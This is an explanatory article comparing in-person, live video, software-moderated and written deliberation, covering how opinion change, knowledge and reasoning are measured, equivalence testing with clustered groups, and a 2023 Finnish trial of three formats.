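# Online, in-person, live and asynchronous deliberation: effects on opinions, knowledge and reasoning

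## Deliberation formats and how their effects are measured

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people receive balanced information, give reasons and hear opposing ones before they state a view. Governments, universities and companies organise it to find out what members of the public think about an issue once they have had time to study it. For a long time this usually meant bringing people together in one building for a weekend. Organisers now also hold deliberations by live video, sometimes with software in place of a human moderator, and in writing over days or weeks. It matters whether the same people discussing the same issue would reach the same views in each format, because meeting in person is by far the most expensive option and because a result that changed with the format would be hard to present as what the public thinks on reflection.

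### The deliberative poll

Many comparisons of formats start from the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated in 1988. It grew out of dissatisfaction with ordinary polling. George Gallup, a founder of the modern opinion poll, wrote in 1939 that newspapers, radio and sample surveys had in effect created a national town meeting (revisited in Fishkin and Luskin, 2005). But most poll respondents have not discussed the issue first, as people at a town meeting do. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance", meaning that citizens have little reason to spend time learning about policies over which they have almost no individual influence.

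The organisers first survey a random sample of the population. They then send the participants briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, and invite them to one place, typically for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, and each group prepares questions. Experts and politicians who disagree with one another answer these questions in plenary sessions. At the end the participants answer the original questionnaire again. Bradburn (1998) reduces the design to three steps (survey, deliberate, resurvey) and puts the gap between the two surveys at three to eight weeks. Some polls, such as the Tomorrow's Europe event that Fishkin and Luskin describe in *The Academic debate*, add a questionnaire on arrival. The extra survey helps to separate changes of opinion that happen at home, once people know that a discussion is coming, from those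 that happen during the weekend.

The first deliberative poll opened in Manchester on 15 April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* that 301 people from a national British sample met there to discuss rising crime. Stanford now counts more than 150 such events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

Moderators in this design do very little. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), Fishkin's centre instructs them not to express opinions, add information, correct false statements, take a show of hands or push for agreement. The last instruction matters for measurement because a deliberative poll produces several hundred individual questionnaires, which researchers can compare with each person's earlier answers. Some other deliberative bodies produce a joint recommendation instead.

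People who compare AI models with human values have to decide which human answers to use, and the argument for deliberative polls applies to them as well. An ordinary poll captures "top of the head" reactions to headlines, according to *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022). Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites research on "doorstep opinions", which people produce for the interviewer without really holding them. If a model's answer on some policy differs from the average survey answer, the model may be out of line with what people value, or the respondents may never have thought about the policy and would answer differently after an hour considering the arguments. Considered answers remove some of that ambiguity, which makes them more attractive as reference judgments (human answers used as the standard for a model's answers).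 They also cost far more to collect, so their appeal depends partly on whether a cheaper format gives the same answers.

### What the word "online" runs together

A three-week text forum and a one-hour video call are both online but have little else in common. Davies and Chandler (2011) reviewed the early evidence in *Online Deliberation Design* and broke the design of a deliberation into separate choices. Five of them matter most for comparing formats: whether participants are in the same place, whether they take part at the same time, whether they speak or write, whether others can identify them, and who or what moderates. The table shows how three common formats usually combine these choices.

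| | Weekend in a hotel | Automated video platform | Written forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Timing | Live | Live | Asynchronous, over days or weeks |
| Medium | Speech | Speech with video | Text |
| Identity | Faces visible | Faces and screen names visible | Often anonymous or under a pseudonym |
| Moderator | Trained person | Software, with human supervisors | Person, software or nobody |

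These combinations are conventional, and designers can choose others. For example, text chat is written but live, while voicemail is spoken but asynchronous. Text messages fall between live and asynchronous, since the recipient may answer in ten seconds or the next day. A meeting in one room can also include an online part. Davies and Chandler mention events by the organisation AmericaSpeaks at which each table typed its ideas into a laptop and a central team combined them on a shared display.

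The term "moderated" also covers a wide range of roles. Davies and Chandler reproduce a list of eleven, including greeting newcomers, settling conflicts, summarising the debate, supplying expert knowledge and deleting messages without telling the writer why. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports that, within a single format, heavier moderation made participants see the procedure as less fair and the resulting policy as less legitimate.

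A study that compared the hotel with the forum would therefore change all five things at once, and it couldn't show which of them had produced a difference. Researchers can learn more by changing fewer things at a time. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares in-person groups with a human moderator, online groups with a human moderator and online groups with an automated one. Comparing the two human-moderated formats comes close to testing the effect of place alone, and comparing the two online formats comes close to testing the effect of moderation alone.

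Format also affects how friendly participants become and who takes part, neither of which appears in a list of technical features. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the best-known automated platform and have an interest in its success, concede that they have not managed to reproduce online the friendliness that develops over coffee and shared meals. A carer can join a video session without travelling but needs a quiet room and a decent connection, and people who have committed less to an event drop out more easily. Participants must all be free at the same time for a live session and must keep coming back to a forum. In practice, the formats attract somewhat different people unless a researcher assigns them at random, whereas the question about the hotel, the video call and the forum was about the same people in each.

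### How the Stanford platform runs a session

The need for human moderators limits the scale of deliberation. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of platforms for mass deliberation, cites an estimate of one moderator for every 20 users, along with evidence that moderators' own beliefs can bias a discussion. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a browser-based video-conferencing site that follows the rules of the deliberative poll, is an attempt to do without human moderators. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, about bullying and harassment in virtual reality, took place in December 2022, with 7,863 people from 32 countries assigned to 890 rooms.

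A room is one small group, and the software's makers aim for 8 to 15 people in each. Actual rooms are often at or below the bottom of that range. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) analysed four sets of rooms that averaged between 7.7 and 8.7 people. The software randomly assigns the people who have arrived to rooms. Participants watch a welcome video and instructions, introduce themselves, and then work through three to six agenda items. For each item, the screen shows arguments for and against that the organisers have vetted.

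Everyone's microphone is off by default. To speak, participants click a button and join a queue that the whole group can see. When a participant's turn comes, the software switches on their microphone, enlarges their picture and starts a 45-second countdown, after which the next person begins. The previous speaker may rejoin at the end of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops, and must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. People use this mainly to report sound problems or ask for clarification. An early version gave some people priority in the queue to even out speaking time. Speaking time became slightly more equal, but testers preferred an order they could understand.

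If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room. If one person has been silent for a set period, typically three minutes, only that person sees a prompt, which sometimes includes the argument that the group has discussed least. A human moderator can hardly do this without singling the person out publicly. The software skips some prompts at random, so researchers can compare what people do with and without a prompt. In the 2024 study, an individual prompt made the person 65 percent more likely to ask to speak within the next 30 seconds.

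Software also transcribes the conversation live and scores it for abusive language. A high score, a banned word or a participant's complaint triggers a private poll of the uninvolved group members. The result goes to human supervisors, who can mute or remove the speaker. The supervisors' role seems to have grown. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an early version in which a majority vote of the group was enough to cut the speaker off for a few minutes.

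The group also controls the pace. Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next item, and the vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. The software suggests moving on when the group has used 90 percent of an item's time, and again at 100 percent. At 120 percent it moves the group on regardless, except on the last item, which ends at 100 percent.

The group spends the final 15 minutes on its questions for the experts. Each participant submits one. The participants rank the questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. Starting with the top-ranked question, the participants suggest improvements and the question's author edits the wording. The group then ranks the questions twice more to select the two it sends to the plenary session.

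The platform's makers call it "AI-assisted" because the group makes the key decisions and the software carries them out. This is accurate for the votes on pace and the choice of questions, but less so for the rest of the session, because the organisers set the agenda, the on-screen arguments and the length of turns in advance. The software also lacks judgment about people. Ashish Goel, one of the platform's designers, told Stanford HAI that a human moderator can read body language and sense the undercurrents in a room. Only comparisons with human-moderated groups can show whether groups need that to reach the same views.

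### Opinions, knowledge and reasoning

Opinion change has two common measures, and they can give very different pictures of the same event. Net opinion change is the difference between the group's average answer before and after deliberation. Gross opinion change is the average size of the individual movements, whatever their direction. For n people:

net change = (1/n) × Σ (after − before)

gross change = (1/n) × Σ |after − before|

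Suppose that five people rate a proposal to ban cars from a city centre, from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour).

| Person | Before | After | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| E | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | net 0, gross 2 |

The average is 5 both times, so net change is zero. Yet four of the five people changed their answer, and the average change across the group, ignoring direction, was two points. E went from the strongest supporter to a mild opponent. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin make the same point about real deliberations, and argue that net change matters more for democracy than individual change. Net change could alter the outcome of a vote. In a 2007 poll in Sofia, for instance, the share who agreed that the government should hire more Roma police officers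 rose from 32 to 56 percent, a net change of 24 points. At least 24 percent of the participants must have changed their answer, and many more may have done so in both directions.

Net change alone is a weak test for comparing formats. In the car example, a forum on which nobody changed their mind would also score zero, just like the group above. Researchers cannot observe the same people deliberating on an issue for the first time in two formats, so they have to compare different groups. Two groups can reach the same average even if their members' opinions changed in different ways.

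*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers three finer measures for deliberative polls: whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group became more or less spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them. In the car example, the order of the five people changed, the standard deviation fell from 2 to about 1.7, and the two people who started furthest from the middle, A and E, both moved towards it. The softening measure can overstate the effect of discussion, because some people who give an extreme answer do so partly by chance and will give a milder one the next time even without discussion. The same random variation inflates gross change.

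A control group helps separate the effects of deliberation from other causes of change. Its members answer both surveys without deliberating, and researchers subtract their change from the participants' change, which also removes the effect of that month's news. Gelauff and colleagues describe a variant by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who had two groups deliberate on different topics and used each as the control for the other. Everyone in both groups had agreed to deliberate on the platform, so differences between the groups cannot come from who accepts such an invitation.

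Knowledge gain is the rise in the share of factual questions on the topic that participants answer correctly. Someone who gets three of eight questions right before and five right after has gained 25 percentage points. It is the most straightforward measure, but it covers only the facts the researchers chose to ask about, and people may remember a question from the first survey and look up the answer. Knowledge gain alone does not explain opinion change. In their analysis of the Manchester poll, Luskin and colleagues examined how much people's views changed because of what they had learned and how much because of the small group they happened to be in.

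Reasoning quality, meaning how well participants justify their claims and engage with opposing ones, is the hardest outcome to measure. Researchers either score transcripts or ask the participants. In 2011 Davies and Chandler found no agreed measure. The Discourse Quality Index, an established scale, was developed in research on parliamentary debates. Coders use it to rate speeches on openness of participation, justification, concern for the common good, respect and constructiveness. For the Stanford platform, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues rated single contributions from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the speaker gives examples or anecdotes, introduces new ideas, builds on what others have said, and raises points likely to improve the discussion that follows. Eight research assistants and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored the same 30 statements. The model came closer to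 the average human rating than a single assistant did, but the combined ratings of three assistants did better than the model on all four criteria.

Scores like these are easy to apply to thousands of contributions, but they do not transfer easily between formats. The first of the four points is given for anecdotes, so a tight argument without one gets a low mark. The researchers also excluded statements under 100 characters because short transcripts are unreliable, which removed brief replies that showed someone was listening. A scale designed for long parliamentary speeches may be unfair to people who have 45 seconds to speak, and a forum post revised for an hour will probably look better reasoned than the same thought spoken aloud. Asking participants to rate the reasoning avoids comparing speech with text, but people who enjoyed a discussion may rate it too generously.

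## Why format might change judgments, and how equivalence is tested

Researchers have variously predicted that deliberating online would be worse than meeting in person, better, or hardly different. In *Online versus face-to-face deliberation*, Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini (2012) complained of much speculation about the two settings but no systematic comparison. The predictions are still useful because each implies a different pattern in opinions, knowledge and reasoning, and some of these patterns do not show up in the average opinion.

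### What being in the same room might do

Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004) reported on the first online deliberative poll in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* and gave arguments for both formats. Voices over the internet lack the immediacy of a meeting, and online participants miss the informal talk between sessions, so meeting in person may involve participants more deeply and teach them more about people unlike themselves. But online discussion may be "emotionally cooler, more cognitive", which they suggest could be a good thing.

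Much of the older communication theory favours meeting in person. Min (2007), in *Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation*, summarises social presence theory, which holds that communication works best when people have nonverbal cues such as facial expressions, and media richness theory, which holds that "lean" media such as text are poor at conveying emotionally complex messages. Davies and Chandler explain that the need for a rich medium depends on the task. When people understand a problem in different ways, they need quick feedback and tone of voice to first agree on what the problem is. In one study, people commenting on a co-author's draft preferred text for pointing out spelling mistakes and voice for saying that a passage had missed the main point. Most policy questions are closer to the second task. Media richness theory therefore implies a clear disadvantage for text and a much smaller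 one for live video, although Davies and Chandler describe the evidence for the theory as mixed.

Min objects that these theories are about conveying emotion, whereas deliberation depends on reasons, which people can put into words. This is only partly convincing, because participants probably have to trust a speaker a little before they take an argument seriously, and it is easy to misjudge tone in text. Davies and Chandler cite a study in which email users misread the tone of messages but believed they had read it correctly. In the study of co-authors, people who typed their comments were blunter than people who spoke them.

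The cues that build trust can also put pressure on people. Someone who has just had breakfast with the group may not want to be the only one against the proposal. Davies and Chandler cite research in which people who communicated by computer conformed less to the dominant opinion, and experiments in which text chat spread contributions more evenly and drew out minority views. Across nine foreign policy topics, Luskin and colleagues found that opinions within small groups became less spread out 73 percent of the time in person and 64 percent online. The gap is consistent with greater pressure to conform in person, but it is small, and a group can also converge because everyone has heard the same good argument.

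Having fewer cues does not help everyone. Davies and Chandler report that online deliberation does not seem to reduce the aversion to conflict of people who dislike deliberating. They also mention low personal involvement as a proposed explanation for the smaller effects of early online polls. Anonymity may even increase conformity. Min describes social identity/deindividuation theory as perhaps the most powerful critique of online discussion. According to this theory, anonymous people lose their sense of individuality and fall back on a group identity, so opinion polarises easily. If so, the risk is mainly in anonymous forums and much lower in video calls with faces and names.

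### Writing at leisure, and reading the booklet

People writing in an asynchronous forum have time to look up facts, revise what they've written and return later. In 2001 and 2002, the Dutch city of Hoogeveen ran both live and asynchronous text forums. According to Davies and Chandler, asynchronous posts averaged 179 words, compared with 30 and 46 in the two live forums. The live forums did modestly better on mutual understanding, and the asynchronous one contained more verbal attacks. These differences may have arisen because different kinds of people chose each forum. However, a more controlled comparison, using a 24-hour forum about global warming and stem cells, also found that asynchronous writers repeated themselves and stated positions more than they answered one another. More time may therefore lead people to give fuller reasons but respond to each other less, although longer posts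 are not necessarily better reasoned.

All these predictions assume that the discussion itself changes minds, but Davies and Chandler raise the possibility that it does not. Some online and offline experiments suggest that people learn as much from studying briefing materials alone, and that attitudes may change mainly because of the materials. Format should then matter little, provided that everyone reads the same materials. But the political scientist Peter Muhlberger told Davies and Chandler that people may need the prospect of a discussion to make them read. If people prepare more for a weekend away than for a video call, format could matter even if it is the reading that changes their minds. Reading may also not account for all of the effect. In a healthcare trial that Gastil (2018) describes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, people who only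 read the materials gained about half as much knowledge as those who attended a three-day panel.

The table draws out what each idea implies, which the theories themselves often leave unstated.

| If this effect dominates | Opinion change | Knowledge gain | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence builds trust and attention | Larger in person | Larger in person | Closer engagement with opposing arguments in person |
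| Presence adds pressure to conform | In person, groups move towards their majority view | About the same | Fewer dissenting arguments in person |
| Writing gives people time | Could go either way: fuller reasons but weaker exchange | Larger in writing, if people look things up | Better justified claims, fewer real replies |
| Briefing materials do most of the work | About the same | About the same | Mostly the booklet's arguments in every format |

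Several of these effects could occur together and cancel out. An online group might reach the same average opinion as an in-person group because its members paid less attention and felt less pressure. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss both effects and wrongly conclude that format made no difference.

### Four standards of sameness

Luskin and colleagues asked whether the two formats moved people in the same direction, to the same degree and in the same "kind" of way. The size of the change differed significantly on eight of their nine policy indices. They still called the overall pattern "strikingly similar", because the two formats did not produce significant changes in opposite directions on any index. Whether the formats count as equivalent therefore depends on whether the test is the size of the change or its direction.

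The proposal to ban cars from a city centre illustrates four such standards, from weak to strong. Suppose average support starts at 5 out of 10 in both formats, and deliberating in person raises it to 7.

The weakest standard requires only that opinions change in the same direction. An online group whose support rises to 5.2 would meet it. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether people support the proposal more after studying it, but a city council could reasonably treat 5.2 and 7 as different advice.

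A stricter standard requires the same size of change, so online support must also rise by about two points. Researchers have to decide in advance how close is close enough. Equal changes lead to equal final opinions only if both groups started with the same opinions. Random assignment makes that likely, but separately recruited samples can easily differ from the start.

An even stricter test of equivalence is whether both formats produce the same final distribution of opinion. In person, nearly everyone might end up between 6 and 8, while online half the participants might end at 4 and half at 10. The average is 7 in both cases, but the in-person result suggests broad, mild support and the online result suggests division. This difference matters for reference judgments when a researcher wants a model to reflect the range of human views as well as their average.

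The strongest standard also requires that opinions change for the same reasons. Two formats could produce identical distributions of opinion even if evidence about air pollution persuaded people in one, while people in the other followed a confident speaker. The match would then be partly luck and might not hold for the next topic. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a study of a climate deliberation in which 962 people used the Stanford platform, includes the hypothesis that opinion changes would show the effect of "identifiable reasons". One way to test this is to check whether people who changed their minds about an argument also changed their minds about the policy, though this cannot show which change came first.

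### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

To compare the size of the change, researchers calculate the between-format difference:

between-format difference = (after − before in format A) − (after − before in format B)

If average support rises by 0.9 points in person and by 0.6 online, the 0.3-point difference has to be tested directly. It is a mistake to test each format separately and conclude that they differ because one change was statistically significant and the other was not.

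A non-significant difference between formats also does not show that they are the same. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and a small study rarely produces a significant result even when there is a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

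Min's experiment compared 27 students who discussed a campus issue in person, 24 who discussed it by typing in a chat room and 30 who did neither. Average willingness to take part in student politics, on a scale from 4 to 28, was 21.5 in person, 20.5 online and 18.5 without deliberation. Only the in-person group scored significantly higher than the group that did not deliberate. But it averaged only one point more than the online group, and Min's published standard deviations give a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.8 to 2.7 for that difference. The formats may be equally good, or typing may lose most of the three-point benefit of meeting in person.

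The same experiment is more informative about knowledge. Students averaged 5.7 correct answers out of seven in person, 5.8 online and 3.9 without deliberation. The interval for the difference between formats rules out a gap of more than about 0.6 of a question, a third of what deliberation added. Both this interval and the one for willingness are narrower than they should be because the calculations treat every student as independent. Min concludes that online deliberation can be as effective as meeting in person, and Gastil lists the study among those that show "equivalencies". The knowledge scores give that conclusion some support, but the willingness scores give it very little.

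### Testing for equivalence

In equivalence testing, the researcher starts by assuming that the formats differ by an amount that matters, rather than that they don't differ, and claims equivalence only if the data make this assumption implausible. Lakens traces the approach to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Researchers may likewise want to show that a cheaper format of deliberation works as well as a more expensive one.

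The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that they are willing to treat as unimportant. With a margin of half a point, the method known as two one-sided tests works as follows:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −0.5 or lower.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of +0.5 or higher.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

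Each test divides the distance between the observed difference and one end of the margin by the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. To claim equivalence in large samples, both distances must be at least 1.645 standard errors. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than the usual 95 because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error. The true difference cannot lie beyond both ends at once, so the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence remains at 5 percent.

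Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. A study may show that the formats are equivalent, show that they differ, or be too imprecise to show either. A very large study could also show both, by detecting a real difference of 0.1 points that is too small to matter.

For knowledge, one of the two tests may be enough. An organiser who wants to replace a hotel weekend with video calls only needs to show that participants do not learn much less, since it would not be a problem if they learned more. Opinions need both tests, because a shift towards the car ban is no better or worse than a shift away from it.

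Choosing the margin is the hardest part. If neither theory nor practice supplies one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to detect. With 100 people per format, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This is practical, but it gives a small study a looser definition of "the same" than a large one. When comparing formats, it would be better to base the margin on how the results will be used, such as the smallest shift that would change a council's decision or alter which of two AI models looked closer to the public.

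### A worked example

Suppose that 237 people deliberate in person and 200 online, and that each person rates a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. Assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both formats. Assume also, for the moment, that every person is an independent observation. Then:

standard error = 2.5 × √(1/237 + 1/200) ≈ 0.24

The 95 percent interval extends about 0.47 points either side of the observed difference.

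The assumption of independence is wrong, however, because people deliberate in groups. Members of a group hear the same speakers, share a moderator and may remember the same nurse's story about night shifts. If that story changes one member's opinion, it will probably change others' too. Ten people from one group therefore provide less information about a format than ten people from ten groups. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues list claims that discussion makes a group's members more alike, pushes them to an extreme or lets some of them dominate. Any of these effects would make changes in the members' opinions correlated.

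A moderator can have the same effect. Gastil describes a study in São Tomé and Príncipe in which more than 3,500 citizens joined day-long discussions in groups of about two dozen. Each group was led by a randomly assigned member of the political elite, and the leaders' own positions strongly predicted their groups' conclusions.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in people's changes that lies between groups and not within them. At 0, members of the same group resemble each other no more than strangers do. At 1, everyone in a group changes by the same amount, and the whole group counts as one person. Assume groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05:

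variance multiplier = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

standard error with groups = 0.24 × √1.45 ≈ 0.29

The 437 participants now provide about as much information as 300 independent people would. The next table shows how precision depends on the assumed correlation.

| Assumed intraclass correlation | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent people) | 0.24 | ±0.47 | ±0.39 |
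| 0.05 | 0.29 | ±0.57 | ±0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | ±0.65 | ±0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | ±0.79 | ±0.66 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and the right value will vary with the topic and the moderator. Some evidence suggests it could be low. When Luskin and colleagues controlled for each person's own starting opinion, the average starting opinion of the rest of the group helped predict that person's change on only one of nine topics online and none in person. But this test covers only the effect of the group's starting opinions, and misses the effect of a memorable speaker or a biased moderator. The correlation may also differ between formats, and should be higher in person if physical presence adds pressure to conform.

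Suppose the study finds a difference of 0.3 points between formats. With a correlation of 0.05, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.87, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant. The 90 percent interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.78, so the formats count as equivalent if the margin is one point. If the margin is half a point, the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

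A study of this size could hardly ever show equivalence to within half a point. The 90 percent interval is ±0.48, so the observed difference would have to be almost exactly zero. Even if the formats had identical effects, this would happen in fewer than one study in ten. Half a point is 0.2 of the assumed standard deviation. For a margin of that size, Lakens says a study needs 429 people per format to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. Allowing for groups of ten raises this to about 620 people, or 62 groups, per format.

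Many published comparisons do not make this allowance. Gastil notes that most of the studies in his review attribute effects to the group but test them on individuals, which usually makes intervals too narrow. The problem is larger when each format has only one event. Everyone at a weekend event in a hotel hears the same experts and reads the same morning's news, so the whole event is in a sense a single group, and no formula can separate the effect of the format from that of the particular weekend.

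## The Finnish trial of in-person, video and automated deliberation

In November 2023, researchers in Finland randomly assigned participants in a deliberative poll, called the Citizens' Parliament, to meet in a hotel, talk on video with a human moderator, or talk on video with an automated one. All three formats had the same topics, briefing materials and experts, and took place within nine days. Differences between the formats are therefore unlikely to be due to the news or the choice of speakers.

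Åbo Akademi, Tampere University and Stanford organised the trial with the Finnish Parliament and Sitra, a public innovation fund. They wanted to give Parliament a considered public opinion on citizens' initiatives, which are petitions that go to Parliament once 50,000 people have signed them. They also wanted to know whether online discussion, with a human or an automated moderator, works as well as in-person discussion, one organiser told Mattila (2025) for *Puntarointia päätöksenteon tueksi?*, a thesis on the event's political influence. Stanford had built the automated moderator and was therefore helping to test its own product.

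### Recruitment and procedure

*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' account of the trial. The organisers invited a random sample of 30,000 people, giving some extra weight to the young and the less educated, who are harder to recruit. About 8 percent (2,333 people) volunteered. The organisers sorted the volunteers by gender, age, education, language and electoral district, and drew participants at random from each category. In the end, 671 people each took part for one weekend and received €200.

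The participants closely matched the Finnish population in gender, language and region, but they were younger. People aged 18 to 34 made up 39 percent of participants and 24 percent of Finns, while people aged 65 to 80 made up 17 percent of participants and 29 percent of Finns. This age difference affects how well the results represent Finland, but it should not distort the comparison between formats, because all three drew on the same pool.

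The lottery placed 237 people with the automated moderator on Stanford's platform, 234 in Zoom calls and 200 in a Helsinki hotel. Within each format, a second lottery formed groups of about ten, or roughly 20 to 24 groups per format. The same people moderated the Zoom and hotel groups, so neither format had better human moderators. They had instructions to step in only when the conversation dried up or when someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful. Online participants used their real names and appeared on video.

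A week before the event, everyone received a booklet with facts and with arguments for and against each initiative. During the weekend they watched a video summary of it, talked in their groups and put questions to three panels of experts. They then rated four statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree), as they had done beforehand:

- **Drug consumption rooms:** the law should allow a trial of supervised rooms where people can use illegal drugs.
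- **Cannabis:** its use, possession, home growing, production and sale should be legal, with age limits.
- **Fuel price:** fuel must stay reasonably priced, so that people are free to travel in whatever way suits them best.
- **Diesel tax:** the state should abolish a tax on diesel vehicles and turn the tax subsidy for diesel into one for biofuels.

The two fuel statements are weaker measures than the two on drugs. One is about reasonable prices, which few people would oppose, and it omits how the initiative would achieve them, by regularly adjusting fuel duty. The other, on diesel, combines two proposals, so a person who likes only one has no obvious answer.

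In both comparisons, the formats differed in more than one way. In-person participants also shared meals and a hotel, so any effect of meeting in person includes the effect of what happened between sessions. The two online formats used different software as well as different moderators. Groups on Zoom could talk fairly freely, while groups on Stanford's platform had to use its queue and 45-second turns. If the automated groups did worse, the cause could be the lack of a human moderator or the rules for taking turns.

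### How far opinions moved

Jäske (2024), one of the organisers, presented the averages for each format in slides in January 2024. Weighting these by the number of people in each format gives the same averages for all participants as the organisers' report.

| | Automated moderator, online | Human moderator, online | Human moderator, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 → 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 → 6.7 (+1.0) |
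| Cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 → 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 → 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Fuel price | 7.5 → 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 → 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 → 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Diesel tax | 6.2 → 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 → 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 → 4.2 (−1.8) |
| Share of knowledge questions correct | 0.31 → 0.51 (+0.20) | 0.32 → 0.58 (+0.26) | 0.30 → 0.54 (+0.24) |

On each of the four topics, average opinion moved in the same direction in all three formats, and it moved furthest in person. The four changes, added together regardless of direction, total 6.1 points in person, 4.1 online with a human moderator and 3.1 online with the automated moderator. Opinion therefore moved about two thirds as far online with a human moderator as it did in person, and about half as far with the automated one.

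The automated format fell short of in-person deliberation almost entirely on the two fuel topics, where it produced 31 percent of the in-person movement. On the two drug topics it produced 80 percent, more than video with a human moderator did.

The next table shows how much further participants in one format moved than those in another. A positive number means participants in the first format named moved further in the overall direction of change across all participants. The intervals are based on the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points for individual changes and groups of ten.

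| | In person vs human online | In person vs automated | Human online vs automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption rooms | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cannabis | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fuel price | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Diesel tax | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval if the intraclass correlation is 0.05 | ±0.57 | ±0.57 | ±0.54 |
| 95% interval if it is 0.20 | ±0.79 | ±0.79 | ±0.76 |

Three of the twelve gaps are statistically significant under either assumption: the gaps on both fuel topics between the hotel and automated formats, and the gap on the fuel price between the two online formats. With the lower correlation, all three would also remain significant after a standard correction for making twelve comparisons. The standard deviation of 2.5 is a guess, but it would have to be above 4.5 before any of the three stopped being significant. Jäske gives averages to one decimal place, so rounding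 could put any gap off by as much as 0.2, which matters more for the smaller gaps.

The in-person groups also started half a point lower than the automated groups on the fuel price, but this does not explain why they fell further. Extreme answers tend to become more moderate on a second survey even without deliberation, so adjusting for starting opinions would probably widen the gap.

The comparison between the hotel and Zoom is less clear. Only the diesel gap of 0.6 falls outside its interval, and that could be due to rounding. But the measured shift was larger in person on all four topics, by an average of half a point. A test that combined the topics would be more sensitive than four separate ones, though how much more depends on whether the same individuals changed their minds on every topic. If they did, the average gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. If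 changes on the four topics were unrelated, it is about 3.4 standard errors, which is strong evidence that people moved further in person.

### The organisers' conclusion

The organisers have described these results in different ways. In a news item published before the slides, Sitra quoted Kimmo Grönlund, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the format did not seem to significantly affect opinions or participants' experience. In the slides, Jäske wrote that the changes appeared largest in person, that the statistical analysis was unfinished and that the automated groups were an exception to the fall in support on the fuel price. The organisers' full report of April 2024 breaks opinions down by gender, age and education, but not by format. In a 2025 conference abstract, Herne and Grönlund acknowledge slight differences in the degree of change but conclude that, overall, format did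 not affect the outcomes.

That conclusion is right about the direction of the change but much harder to defend for its size, at least on fuel. Support on the fuel price fell by 1.8 points in person and by 0.4 with the automated moderator. Under the same assumptions as before, a fall of 0.4 is barely distinguishable from no change. "Slight" fairly describes the differences on drugs, but not the difference on fuel.

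The choice of format could have changed the reported conclusion about the diesel tax. The organisers reported that the initiative no longer had majority support after deliberation because the average for all participants was 4.9, though an average just under 5 does not show that fewer than half agreed. The averages by format were 5.5 (mild support), 5.0 (indifference) and 4.2 (mild opposition). If the organisers had run only the automated format, they would probably have announced that the initiative kept its support, and a benchmark built on the result would have had the opposite label. The overall average also depends on how participants are weighted. Weighting each age group by its share of the population raises the average after deliberation from 4.9 to about 5.2, because older participants were more attached to the initiative.

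Mattila found that parliamentary committees made hardly any use of the trial's results and that neither their reports nor the plenary debates cited them. One reason was that average shifts in opinion gave politicians no arguments to use.

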